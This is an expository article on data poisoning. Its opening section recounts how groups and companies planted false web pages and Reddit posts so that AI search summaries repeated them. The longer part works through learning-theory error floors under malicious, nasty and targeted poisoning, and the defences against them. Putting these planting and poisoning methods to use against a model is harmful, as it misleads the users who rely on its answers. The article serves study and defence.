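The best-publicised successful attacks of 2026 probably did not involve training. Many chatbots and search engines look up web pages when a user asks a question and have a model summarise them. A false page can change the summary without changing the model.

In June, AI summaries on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that invents false stories for AI systems to repeat, had been spreading it. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames both the group and the software's poor handling of its sources. DuckDuckGo used other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which had a version dated March. The posts gave June 7 as the date of death, so the story could not have been in that version's training data.

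AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the answer appears to have been corrected and that Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts satire.

Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and named themselves the best competitor among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated this within 24 hours, far too soon for anyone to have trained a new model on it. Companies exploit the same weakness for profit. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers have flooded a biohacking Reddit group with posts meant to influence ChatGPT and Google's AI answers.

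When a model answers from a live web search, its operator can correct the answer by dropping the false page from the search results. But if a later crawl collects that page and a model is trained on it, deleting the page will not undo its effect on the model.

### Does a larger corpus favour the attacker?

A larger corpus draws on more pages, which gives outsiders more places to plant text. Suppose an attacker plants k pages on a web of W pages, and a developer collects n pages at random. The corpus will contain about k·n/W poisoned pages, so their number grows with n while their share stays at about k/W. If 10,000 of 10 billion pages are planted, a crawl of one billion pages collects about 1,000 of them and a crawl of five billion collects about 5,000. The poisoned share is about 0.0001% in both cases, and it falls only if the extra data come from sources the attacker has not reached.

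Curation removes most planted text, but it also removes most other text. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters after text extraction, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. If 1,000 of a million such pages were poisoned, 55 poisoned pages and about 72,000 clean ones would remain. The number of poisoned pages would fall by almost 95%, but their share of all pages would fall only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

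At these rates, about 18 comments must get into the extracted text for each one that reaches the corpus, so curation is a real obstacle for an attacker who needs a certain number of documents. It is much less of an obstacle for an attacker who can poison a fixed share of the web. A researcher quoted in Fortune (Nolan, 2025) warned developers not to rely on dataset size alone, and mentioned preliminary evidence that further training on curated, clean data weakens the effect of earlier poison.

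Languages with little text online are probably easier targets, since the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of what a crawler can find. Graf and colleagues raise this concern about comments. Carlini and colleagues estimated that Wikipedia snapshots in 22 of 35 other languages were also easier to poison than the English one, but mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a page will be copied.

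## How much error is unavoidable when a fixed share of the data is corrupted?

If an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, collecting more data doesn't reduce that share. With enough data, a learner can still find a good classifier when labels are flipped at random, but an adversary who chooses the changes can impose an error floor, which is error that remains however many examples the learner receives.

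The lower bounds on error in this section assume that the class of classifiers contains a perfect one. Without tampering, error would fall to zero as the training data grew, so the adversary causes all of the unavoidable error.

### Two rules that produce the same data

Kearns and Li found the minimum unavoidable error under malicious noise, in which the adversary replaces each example with probability η. They proved it by constructing two situations that require different classifiers but produce identical training data.

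Take two rules, A and B, that agree on every input except one, x. Rule A labels x positive and rule B labels it negative. Under the clean distribution, x has probability p. Whenever the adversary may replace an example, it supplies x with the wrong label. The training examples then have these probabilities:

| Training example | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| x, labelled positive | (1 − η)·p | η |
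| x, labelled negative | η | (1 − η)·p |
| Any other input, correctly labelled | (1 − η)·(1 − p) | (1 − η)·(1 − p) |

The two columns are identical when η = (1 − η)·p, which means p = η/(1 − η). The learner then cannot tell which rule is true, even from infinitely many examples. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so it must label x either positive or negative. If it labels x positive, its error is p when B is true, and if it labels x negative, its error is p when A is true. So no learner that returns a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η).

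With η = 10%, p is 11.1%. Out of 1,000 training examples, about 900 are clean, and 100 of those are copies of x with the right label. The other 100 examples are the adversary's copies of x with the wrong label, so the learner sees the right and wrong labels for x about equally often.

By the same formula, a learner can guarantee an error of e only if η is below e/(1 + e). For an error of 10%, the poisoned share must stay below 9.1%. An adversary that controls a larger share can still make the competing hypotheses fit the data equally well, because it can use the surplus to supply uncorrupted examples.

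This argument only requires the class to contain two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which almost any useful class does. (Kearns and Li draw positive and negative examples separately, so their version uses four inputs.) The adversary always plants the same example and never looks at the sample, so the limit also holds for Huber contamination. Knowing the clean distribution would not help the learner, because it is the same in both situations.

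ERM reaches this floor. The true rule disagrees only with planted examples, which are at most a share η of the sample, so the classifier ERM chooses also disagrees with at most a share η. Even if all those disagreements are with clean examples, the classifier gets at most η/(1 − η) of the clean examples wrong. The clean examples that remain were left at random, so they are still a fair sample of the clean distribution, and with enough data the classifier's error rate on new inputs is close to its error rate on them. Finding that classifier may take impractically long, but the floors in this section don't account for computing time.

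The formula doesn't include the VC dimension d, so a richer class has the same floor, though it needs more examples. Kearns and Li found an exception for learners that see only positive examples, such as a filter trained on spam alone. When the rules to be learned require a particular combination of n yes-or-no features, such a learner can guarantee error e on both positive and negative inputs only if η is below e/(n − 1). With 21 features and 1% of the data poisoned, it can't guarantee error below 20%. The adversary can plant one false kind of positive example that is exactly as common as each of 20 genuine kinds, and without negative examples the learner can't tell which kind is false.

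### Replacing chosen examples doubles the floor

A nasty adversary can choose which examples to replace, and Bshouty and colleagues proved that this raises the floor for deterministic classifiers to 2η.

Let x now have probability 2η under the clean distribution. The adversary spends its whole budget of η changing the label on half the copies of x. The labels of x are then half positive and half negative, whether A or B is true. This mixture is halfway between the two rules, which are 2η apart, so the adversary can reach it from either one. A deterministic classifier has to pick one label for x, and if it picks the wrong one, it is wrong on a fraction 2η of all inputs.

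At η = 10%, x accounts for 200 of 1,000 clean examples, and the adversary relabels 100 of them. Each change removes a true copy and adds a false one, so the adversary can create a tie over nearly twice as many inputs as under malicious noise with the same η.

ERM also attains this floor. The true rule disagrees with at most a share η of the tampered sample, so the rule ERM picks does too. The tampered sample differs from the clean one in at most a share η of examples, so ERM's rule disagrees with at most 2η of the clean sample. With enough data, its true error is at most about 2η.

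### Classifiers that answer by chance

A randomised classifier can choose its label for an input at random, using probabilities it has learned. If it labels x positive half the time, it is wrong on half of x's occurrences, whichever rule is true. In the two constructions above, this halves the error, to ½·η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and η under nasty noise.

A randomised classifier tosses a new coin each time x occurs, so its error is p/2 for certain. Tossing a coin once, during training, to choose between rules A and B would give the same expected error, but the actual error would be either zero or p, each with probability one half. The randomised classifier's answer to any single occurrence of x is still no better than a guess, but it can report the probability instead. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, compares this to a weather forecast, which is more useful as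 a probability than as a yes or no.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, showed that randomised classifiers can exceed Kearns and Li's limits. Kearns and Li had remarked that their limits also held for such classifiers. With a randomised classifier, the largest tolerable corrupted share η rises from e/(1 + e) to 2e/(1 + 2e), where e is the target error. For an error of 10%, it rises from 9.1% to 16.7%.

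But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could approach this better limit, half the deterministic floor, only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample of ordinary size, their learner's error fell only to 6/7 of the floor. In most real tasks the learner sees a typical input at most once, so it can't detect conflicting labels for the same input. It has to infer from the class of rules which inputs are in dispute. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues left open whether an ordinary sample was enough to reach half the floor, and Blanc proved in April 2026 that it is.

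### One classifier against every possible rule

Blanc's learner looks for a classifier h that satisfies one condition for every rule c in the class:

(h's mistakes on the examples c gets right) ≤ ½ · (the number of examples c gets wrong).

If h chooses its answers at random, an example it gets wrong 30% of the time counts as 0.3 of a mistake. The true rule is one of the rules, and it gets at most ηn examples wrong, all of them planted. So h makes at most ηn/2 mistakes on the (1 − η)·n clean examples, and its error on them is at most ½·η/(1 − η). Because the true rule is unknown, the condition must hold for every rule. The value of η can also be unknown, since it doesn't appear in the condition.

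Blanc uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem to prove that a classifier can satisfy all these conditions at once. The proof considers a game in which the learner picks a classifier and an opponent picks the rule for which the condition fails by the largest margin. By the theorem, a learner that may randomise does as well choosing first as it would if it knew the probabilities with which the opponent picks each rule. Blanc therefore only needs to show that a learner who knows those probabilities can satisfy the condition on average.

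We can do that one example at a time. Suppose the rules that label an input positive have a total probability of 60%, and h outputs positive with probability q.

- If the example's label is positive, 60% of the rules get it right while h is wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 40% get it wrong. The condition becomes 0.6·(1 − q) ≤ 0.2, so q must be at least 67%.
- If the label is negative, the condition becomes 0.4·q ≤ 0.3, so q must be at most 75%.

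Any q from 67% to 75% works, whichever label the adversary gave the example. If the rules are split evenly, q must be 50%, and if 90% of them label the example positive, q must be at least 94%. The classifier should lean towards the majority, but not follow it completely when the split is close.

To find suitable probabilities, Blanc's algorithm starts from any rule in the class. It uses ERM on a reweighted sample to find the rule for which the condition fails by the largest margin, gives that rule some weight, and repeats. This takes on the order of 1/ε rounds, where ε is the excess error. The procedure is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956. ChatGPT-5 suggested this connection to Blanc.

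With probability 16/19, the finished classifier draws seven rules at random according to their weights and gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it draws a single rule the same way and follows it. For the input where rules holding 60% of the weight answer positive, the classifier answers positive 69% of the time.

A learner that always follows a single randomly chosen rule would not reach the floor. Suppose each rule in the class labels exactly one of ten inputs positive, and the training data contain all ten equally often, always labelled negative. This can happen at η = 10% if the truly positive input never occurs naturally and the adversary planted every copy of it. Each false rule is then wrong on the one naturally occurring input it labels positive, and a learner that only mixes single rules can't guarantee an error below 10%. A majority vote of several different rules labels every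 input negative, which is correct on every input that occurs naturally.

### Removing examples without a trace

Blanc's classifier also does better than ERM under nasty noise. Its mistakes on the surviving clean examples still make up at most η/2 of the sample. It may also be wrong on everything the adversary removed, which adds another η. The total is at most 3η/2, compared with 2η for ERM.

Blanc proves that no learner can do better if the clean distribution is unknown. To see why, take η = 10% and suppose that inputs u and v each make up 10% of the clean distribution. A very large number of rare inputs share the other 80%, and the class can label all these inputs in any way. The adversary replaces nearly all copies of v with wrongly labeled copies of u and gives the few remaining copies of v the wrong label, so v now looks like one of the rare inputs.

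The learner sees u in 20% of the data, with its labels evenly split, along with many rare inputs whose labels are consistent. Guessing at random on u adds 5 percentage points of error. The learner reasonably trusts the labels of the rare inputs, since all but one are right. The exception is v, and misclassifying it adds another 10 points. The total error is 15%, or 3η/2.

A learner that knew the clean distribution would notice that u is twice as common as it should be and that v has almost disappeared. It could then toss a coin for v as well, with a total error of 5 + 5 = 10%. Blanc shows that an error of η is always achievable in this setting. For each rule, the learner estimates the fewest changes the adversary could have made if that rule were true, counting both contradicted labels and shifts in how often inputs appear. It then looks for a classifier whose distance from each rule is no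 more than that rule's estimate. The estimate for the true rule is at most about η, so the classifier's error is too. Nobody has yet found an efficient way to do this, even with ERM as a subroutine. The learner can use a clean unlabelled sample instead of knowing the full distribution.

If the adversary can change only labels, it can't hide any inputs, and a randomised classifier can again reach an error of η. The learner can follow the weighted majority of rules. If rules with 60% of the weight say positive, the majority answer disagrees with the other 40%, while the example's label, whether positive or negative, disagrees with at least 40%. So, averaged over the rules, the classifier disagrees with a rule no more often than the labels do, and the labels disagree with the true rule on at most a share η of the examples. Deterministic classifiers still have a floor of 2η, because the adversary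 in the argument for that floor changed only labels.

| Corruption | Classifier | Error floor | η = 1% | η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Deterministic | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious noise | Deterministic | η/(1 − η) | 1.01% | 11.1% |
| Malicious noise | Randomised | ½·η/(1 − η) | 0.51% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise | Deterministic | 2η | 2% | 20% |
| Nasty noise, clean distribution unknown | Randomised | 3η/2 | 1.5% | 15% |
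| Nasty noise, clean distribution known | Randomised | η | 1% | 10% |
| Label-only corruption | Deterministic | 2η | 2% | 20% |
| Label-only corruption | Randomised | η | 1% | 10% |

ERM reaches every deterministic floor in the table, so a developer who uses it need not know what kind of tampering to expect. No single learner reaches all the randomised floors, because the same data can require different classifiers under different kinds of tampering. Suppose one input makes up 30% of the training data, with two positive labels for every negative one. Under malicious noise at η = 10%, the adversary may have planted all the negative labels, and the classifier must answer positive at least 75% of the time to meet the floor. Under label-only corruption at η = 20%, the adversary may have flipped all the positive ones, and the classifier must answer positive at most 67% of the time. A developer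 can compromise by using Blanc's learner for malicious noise, which has an error of at most 3η/2 under label-only corruption and is still better than ERM.

### Why frequent inputs matter

At η = 10%, the error floors of 11.1% and 20% for deterministic classifiers depend on a single input that makes up 11.1% or 20% of the clean distribution. If there are many disputed inputs, each of them rare, a deterministic classifier can do what a randomized one does and compromise between the two possible labelings, following one on some of the inputs and the other on the rest.

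Thresholds on a number line show how a deterministic learner can match the error floor for randomised learners. Suppose 11.1% of the clean distribution lies between two candidate thresholds, spread smoothly, and a malicious adversary with η = 10% has planted enough false examples there to make both labels equally common at every point. A threshold that splits this region's probability in half is wrong on 5.6% of inputs, whichever candidate is right.

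For other classes, the learner can toss a coin for each input in advance and keep the result. If 10,000 equally common inputs make up the disputed 11.1%, about half the fixed answers will be wrong, and the error will typically be within 0.06 percentage points of 5.6%. Blanc proves that this works whenever no single input is too frequent. The extra error of deterministic classifiers therefore comes entirely from frequent inputs, and Blanc sees little reason not to memorise their labels in practice. The developer would still have to get the right labels from a source the adversary can't reach.

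### What extra examples buy

More examples bring a learner closer to the floor, and the last stretch is expensive. Suppose a learner must guarantee an error of e, and the poisoned share η is below the limit e/(1 + e) by a small gap Δ. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that a learner returning a deterministic classifier needs at least about

e/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term comes from the near-tie over x. True labels outnumber false ones by a share of the sample close to Δ, while the random fluctuation in that share is about √(e/n). The learner can identify the majority only once n exceeds about e/Δ².

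ERM needs about d·e/Δ² examples, which close to the limit is d times as many. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave learners that come close to the lower bound for two particular classes, one of which consists of unions of at most d intervals on a line. An earlier paper on these results, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, notes that ERM's disadvantage appears when η is close to the limit and d is large enough, and only for some distributions. For e = 10% and d = 10, the two expressions give:

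| Poisoned share (η) | Gap to the limit (Δ) | Examples any learner needs | Examples ERM needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.09% | 1 point | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 8.99% | 0.1 points | 110,000 | 1 million |
| 9.08% | 0.01 points | 10 million | 100 million |
| 9.09% | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

When the corrupted share η is far below the limit, poisoning hardly affects the amount of data needed. Kearns and Li showed that if η is below e/4, any classifier that disagrees with at most a fraction e/2 of the sample has an error below e with high probability. For a class of 1,000 classifiers, with e = 5% and η = 1%, their proof requires about 5,900 examples of each label for 99% confidence. This number grows in proportion to 1/e, as it does without poisoning.

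Blanc's randomised classifier needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the malicious-noise floor, the same slow rate as in ordinary learning when no classifier in the class is perfect. With d = 10 and η = 10%, and ignoring constants, the error would be about 15.6% at 1,000 examples, 6.6% at 100,000 and 5.7% at 10 million, so the second hundredfold increase in data removes less than one percentage point. When only the labels are corrupted, the known rate is worse, of order d/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors, although nobody has shown that so many examples are necessary.

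### When the damage is smaller

An error floor limits what a learner can guarantee for every rule in the class and every clean distribution. An attack on a particular dataset may do much less damage. In Kearns and Li's construction, the damage is greatest when the adversary can add just enough false copies of x to match the true ones. Suppose η is 10% and x makes up 30% of the clean distribution. True copies of x then make up 27% of the training data and false ones at most 10%, so ERM still labels x correctly. If x makes up only 2% of the clean distribution, false copies can easily outnumber true ones, but the resulting error is only 2%.

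To do more damage, the adversary must combine many small groups of inputs, which is possible only if the class contains a rule that is wrong on exactly those groups. With thresholds, for example, if the clean inputs are spread evenly along the line, the adversary can move ERM's threshold past about 11% of them. But if they form two tight clusters, each with half the data and on opposite sides of the true threshold, any threshold that misclassifies one cluster gets 45% of the training data wrong. The adversary controls only 10%, so it cannot make ERM choose such a threshold, and ERM's error on the clean distribution stays at zero.

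The adversary also has to know where the clean data are vulnerable. It must know p and η exactly to create a perfect tie, but it needs less precision to fool ERM, because it only has to make false labels on x outnumber true ones.

A learner with a measured error below 2η may still be vulnerable to poisoning, because the attacker may not have chosen the most damaging inputs. Even when the unavoidable error is low on average, it can be concentrated on a single input. At η = 1%, the adversary in Kearns and Li's construction raises average error by only about one percentage point, but the whole increase comes from one input, x, which the classifier gets wrong every time.

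## What if the attacker wants only one prediction to be wrong?

The error floors in the previous section concern average error, but some attackers care about only one prediction. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who alters a bank's training data so that the bank's model approves their application. The applicant doesn't care about the model's other decisions, and can use every allowed change on examples that affect this one.

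In the usual model of this attack, the adversary sees the training sample and one test example, the target, before replacing up to a fraction η of the sample. The learner doesn't know the target, and its error is the fraction of targets for which some permitted replacement would make its prediction wrong.

That share can be much larger than the error of any one poisoned classifier, because the adversary can tamper differently for each target. Suppose a dataset has a million examples and η is 0.1%, so the adversary can change 1,000 of them. Nine rare inputs appear 500 times each, and the learner gives each input its majority label. Overturning one majority takes 251 changes. An indiscriminate attacker can overturn three of the nine, which adds 0.15 percentage points of error. A targeted attacker only has to overturn the target's majority, so all nine inputs are vulnerable and the error is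 0.45%.

The attack also breaks the independence of training and test data. A classifier's error rate on fresh examples normally predicts its chance of misclassifying the next one, because the next example is chosen independently of the training data. Here the adversary altered the training data to affect a specific example, so the error rate may not predict the classifier's chance of misclassifying that example.

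Three papers established how much error such an adversary can force. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) showed that when the class contains a perfect classifier, error can still fall to zero as the dataset grows if η also shrinks to zero. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for such a class and a fixed η, the lowest achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the class contains no perfect classifier, the lowest achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

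For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, ignoring constants, dη is 1% and √(dη) is 10%. The floors for average error are at most 0.2% at this η and do not depend on d. With constants included, however, the proofs only place the first figure between 0.03% and 42%. For the second, the lower bound is about 0.3 percentage points, and the upper bound is above 100% unless η is below about four in ten million. The two expressions describe how error scales with d and η, but they cannot be used to forecast the error on a particular dataset.

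### Small training sets and many votes

The nine rare inputs also show why the error must grow with d. The adversary's 1,000 changes are enough to relabel all 500 copies of any one of them, so the target's training labels may be unrelated to its true label. If the class can label these inputs in any way, the other examples don't help predict the target's label. No learner can then guarantee being right about the target more than half the time, so the error is at least 0.225%. A class with a larger d can have more such inputs, which raises this minimum.

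A learner can limit the damage by training each classifier on less data. If the adversary can change k of n examples, Gao and colleagues' simplest learner trains on √(n/k) examples picked at random. With a million examples and k = 100, it uses 100, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. With 100 million examples and the same k, it uses 1,000, and the chance is at most 0.1%. More data therefore makes this learner more accurate and safer, as long as k grows more slowly than n.

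An adversary who knows which examples the learner will pick could poison those. To defend against such an adversary, Gao and colleagues split the n training examples into √(kn) parts, where k is the number of examples the adversary can change. They train a classifier on each part and take a majority vote. With a million examples and k = 100, there are 10,000 parts of 100 examples each. Each example belongs to one part, so 100 changes affect at most 100 of the 10,000 votes.

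If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, the parts can't keep growing. Hanneke and colleagues use parts of about 1/(7η) examples, or 143 at η = 0.1%. A million examples make about 7,000 parts, and the adversary's 1,000 changes reach at most a seventh of them. To lose the vote, the learner must already have many wrong classifiers among the parts the adversary didn't touch. A classifier trained on 143 clean examples has an average error of at most about d/143, which is proportional to dη, so this happens only for a share of targets of that order. Further data adds votes without making any single vote more accurate. (The Lethal Dose Conjecture about practical defences rests on a similar trade-off between the number of parts and their size.)

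Larger parts would make the classifiers more accurate but easier to fool. Gao and colleagues proved that for some classes of classifiers, if a learner's error on clean data falls to zero as the dataset grows, an adversary who controls any fixed share of the data can eventually fool it on almost every target. In their example, positive points lie on a circle and negative points on a second circle directly below it. The classifiers are planes through the point midway between the two centres. The adversary flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane fits the altered data perfectly, so the data look like clean data labelled by that plane, and a sufficiently accurate learner will choose a classifier close to it.

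The vote among small parts resists this attack because the attack does not affect most parts. At η = 0.1%, the two arcs hold about 0.07% of the examples, and more than 90% of the parts contain none of them.

Gao and colleagues also attacked several kinds of model trained on real datasets. The more accurate models, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable, and two standard techniques for reducing overfitting did not help.

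### Guessing the next toss of a poisoned coin

If no classifier in the class is perfect, even unaltered examples contradict one another, and the adversary can exploit this. The simplest case is a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p. The learner sees a record of n tosses and must predict one more. The adversary knows how that toss will land and can change up to a fraction η of the record before the learner sees it. Without tampering, the lowest achievable error is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

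Suppose the coin is fair, η is 0.1%, and the learner predicts whichever side is in the majority. Without an attack, its error would be 50%. In a record of 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically varies by about 50. The adversary can change only ten tosses, which seldom reverses the majority, so the error rises to about 58%. In a record of a million tosses, the number of heads varies by about 500, and the adversary can change 1,000. It can nearly always make the majority disagree with the next toss, which raises the error to about 98%. As in the earlier coin example, more data increases the error because the tampering grows faster than the random variation.

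Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. A sensible learner answers tails if the coin always lands tails, and heads if it always lands heads. As the coin's probability of heads, p, rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner answers heads changes continuously from 0 to 1, so at some p it is exactly one half. For a coin with that p, the adversary can get either answer from nearly every record by changing about √n tosses, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The learner's error then approaches 100%, although always answering with the coin's more likely side would give an error of at most 50%.

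Deterministic learners can still be useful when the best classifier is rarely wrong. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best classifier's error, plus a term of order dη. Their analysis of the coin implies that this constant is at least 2.

### Why randomness helps

A randomised learner can pick a few tosses at random and follow their majority. With fewer tosses, it is more likely to misjudge a slightly biased coin, but the adversary has less influence on its answer. For η = 0.1% and a very long record, the normal approximation gives:

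| Tosses the learner uses | Largest excess error without an attack | Excess error under attack, fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.05 points | 23.6 points |

Chornomaz and colleagues suggest using about 1/η tosses, here 1,000. The attacker alters one of them on average, and a majority among 1,000 seldom depends on a single toss. Both kinds of error are then at most of order √η, which is 3.2 percentage points here.

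This works only if the selection is secret. Otherwise, in a record of a million tosses, the adversary could alter all 1,000 of the selected ones. The learner can be just as safe when the adversary sees all its random bits, if it uses them differently. It uses the whole record to calculate the probability that a random selection would have a majority of heads. It then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and answers heads if r is below that probability.

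Suppose the probability is 50% and the next toss will be heads. The adversary can lower the probability to about 47.5%, which changes the answer only if r lies between 0.475 and 0.5. An adversary who sees r knows whether the attack will work, but can't make it work more often. Once r is known, the learner is deterministic and would fail badly on some coin. But the coin's bias was fixed before the learner drew r, so the adversary can't choose a coin to suit r. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any randomised learner can be converted this way without losing any protection.

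### From one coin to any class

No learner can do much better than √η on the coin. To have low excess error without an attack, a learner must usually answer tails when p is √η below one half and heads when p is √η above it. At η = 0.1%, those values of p are 46.8% and 53.2%. Suppose the learner's probability of answering heads rises from 10% to 90% between them.

The adversary can make a coin's p look up to 0.1 percentage points higher or lower than it is, so the values it can imitate span a window 0.2 points wide. About 32 such windows cover the range from 46.8% to 53.2%. The learner's probability of answering heads rises by 80 points over that range, so it rises by at least 2.5 points in at least one window. If the coin's true p is in the middle of that window, the adversary makes p look like the lower end when the next toss will be heads and the upper end when it will be tails. The excess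 error is then at least half the rise, or about 1.3 points. A learner does best by spreading the rise evenly across the windows, but a majority vote over a long record packs nearly all of it into one or two.

For larger d, suppose each training example is a toss of one of ten coins, picked at random, and the target is one more toss of one of them. Only a tenth of the examples are tosses of the target's coin, so an adversary who can alter 0.1% of the dataset can alter 1% of that coin's tosses, and √1% is 10%. With d coins, the same calculation gives √(dη). It applies to any class of VC dimension d, because the class shatters some set of d inputs, and each input can serve as a coin.

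The calculation assumes that tosses of the other coins give no information about the target's coin. If all ten coins had the same bias, the learner could pool their tosses, and the adversary's budget would again be only 0.1% of the relevant data. Chornomaz and colleagues rule this out by drawing each coin's bias independently from a set of values close to one half, chosen so that every learner does badly on average.

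Their learner for general classes picks a classifier at random, with probability proportional to exp(−t × training error). Training an ordinary learner on a small random selection of the data wouldn't be enough, because a few altered examples may lead it to a very different classifier. With the random choice, tampering with a share η of the data changes any classifier's training error by at most η, and therefore its probability by a factor of at most exp(2tη). For a class of 1,000 classifiers and η = 0.1%, the recommended t is about 83. The adversary can raise the probability of any classifier by at most 18%, while three extra percentage points of training error lower a classifier's probability by 92%. The method comes from differential privacy, where it limits how much one person's record can affect a published result.

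If the class is infinite, the learner must first use a small random selection of examples to reduce it to finitely many representative classifiers. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the selection has 50 examples, and the chance that it contains a poisoned one is at most 5%.

### Does the error fall eventually?

Lower bounds in learning theory usually allow a different worst-case distribution for each sample size. In practice, the clean distribution stays much the same while a developer collects more data. A lower bound of the usual kind leaves open the possibility that, on every fixed distribution, the excess error eventually drops below √(dη), even if no single sample size is enough for all distributions.

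Chornomaz and colleagues proved that for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which an adversary can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. The proof builds on the argument with d coins. The biases come from a finite set that doesn't depend on the sample size n, so there are finitely many combinations of d biases. At each sufficiently large n, at least one combination is hard for the learner. Because there are infinitely many such n, at least one combination must be hard at infinitely many of them.

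The learner may do well on that distribution at the sample sizes in between, but there is no size beyond which its error is sure to stay low.

### Targets that are already fragile

For some targets, the share of the data an attacker needs even falls as the dataset grows. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider a deterministic learner and a fixed target. Let q be the probability, over random draws of a clean training set, that the learner gets this target wrong. An adversary who sees the whole training set can raise that probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

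√(n · ln(1/(qγ)))

examples. All the replacements have correct labels, so checking labels would not reveal the attack. For q = 1% and γ = 1%, the formula gives:

| Examples (n) | Replacements | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 303 | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.30% |
| 100,000,000 | 30,349 | 0.030% |

The result follows from concentration of measure, which tosses of a fair coin can illustrate. In a million tosses, there is about a 1% chance of getting at least 501,160 heads and a 99% chance of getting at least 498,840. Changing about 2,300 tosses is therefore enough to turn nearly any record of a million tosses into one of the 1% with the most heads. The same is true of any collection of training sets with a total probability of 1%. If the learner gets the target wrong on such a collection, nearly every other training set can be turned into one of its members by replacing at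 most a few thousand examples.

The original proof showed only that suitable replacements exist, and finding them might have taken impractically long. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later gave attacks that run in polynomial time.

In this setting, as the dataset size n grows, the share of the data an attacker must control falls in proportion to 1/√n, but the number of examples still rises. A larger dataset therefore helps an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data and hinders one who controls a fixed number of examples.

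This is consistent with the bound of order dη, which implies that a good learner keeps most targets safe when η is small, because Mahloujifar and colleagues start from a target that the learner already gets wrong fairly often. Hanneke and colleagues point out that such results do not establish what fraction of targets is vulnerable, which is what their own bound limits. For d = 10 and the shares in the last two rows of the table, dη is 3% and then 0.3%, again ignoring constants. As the dataset grows, the attack needs a smaller share of the data, but with a suitable learner it also works on a smaller share of targets.

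In the vote among 7,000 small classifiers, for example, suppose each gets a certain target wrong with probability 10%. About 700 are then wrong without an attack, and the adversary would have to corrupt roughly 2,800 more to change the result but can make only 1,000 replacements. The probability q that the whole vote is wrong on clean data is below e^(−2240), and for a q this small the formula of Mahloujifar and colleagues gives at least 47,000 replacements. With a fair coin, by contrast, the majority is wrong about the next toss half the time even on clean data, so every target is fragile. This is why the deterministic learner failed so badly there.

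Developers could look for fragile targets by training on several separate samples and noting where the resulting classifiers disagree. They would find only the most fragile ones, because no realistic number of training runs would reveal an error that occurs with a probability of one in a million. A target with such a small q is not much harder to attack, since the number of examples the attacker must replace depends on q through a logarithm. With a million examples, lowering q from 1% to one in a million raises that number from 3,035 to about 4,300.

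## Can robust estimators remove the damage?

Poisoning works partly because ordinary training weights every example equally, however strange it is. Since the 1960s, statisticians have developed robust estimators, which limit how far a small share of bad data can change a result. The simplest use is estimating an average when some of the data is bad, and the methods that solve this problem also help with classification.

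Suppose heights in a population follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. With 1,000 records, the sample mean is typically within about 0.3 cm of the true mean. An adversary who replaces one record with a height of 1 km raises the sample mean by about 100 cm, and a height of 10 km raises it by about 1,000 cm. The median, the middle value of the sorted records, moves only to the next record, usually by less than a millimetre.

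Suppose the adversary uses Huber contamination with η = 10% and plants only very large heights. With plenty of data, the median settles at the height that 55.6% of genuine people fall below, because 0.9 × 55.6% = 50%. That height is 171.4 cm, and making the planted heights even larger doesn't change it. At η = 1% the median moves by 0.13 cm, so the shift is roughly proportional to η. If the adversary can also delete the smallest genuine heights, it can move the median about twice as far.

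No estimator can guarantee an error below 1.4 cm at η = 10%. A population with a mean of 168.6 cm and another with a mean of 171.4 cm can produce the same contaminated data if the adversary adds short people to the taller population and tall people to the shorter one. Any estimate is then off by at least 1.4 cm for one of the two populations. The same argument gave the error floors for classification, and Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) use it in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* to show that the error for a Gaussian mean is at least of order η.

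More records still reduce the median's random error, which is about 12.5/√n cm. At η = 1%, the poison shifts the median by 0.13 cm, and the random error falls to that size at about 10,000 records. With more records than that, most of the error comes from the poison.

### Averages of many measurements

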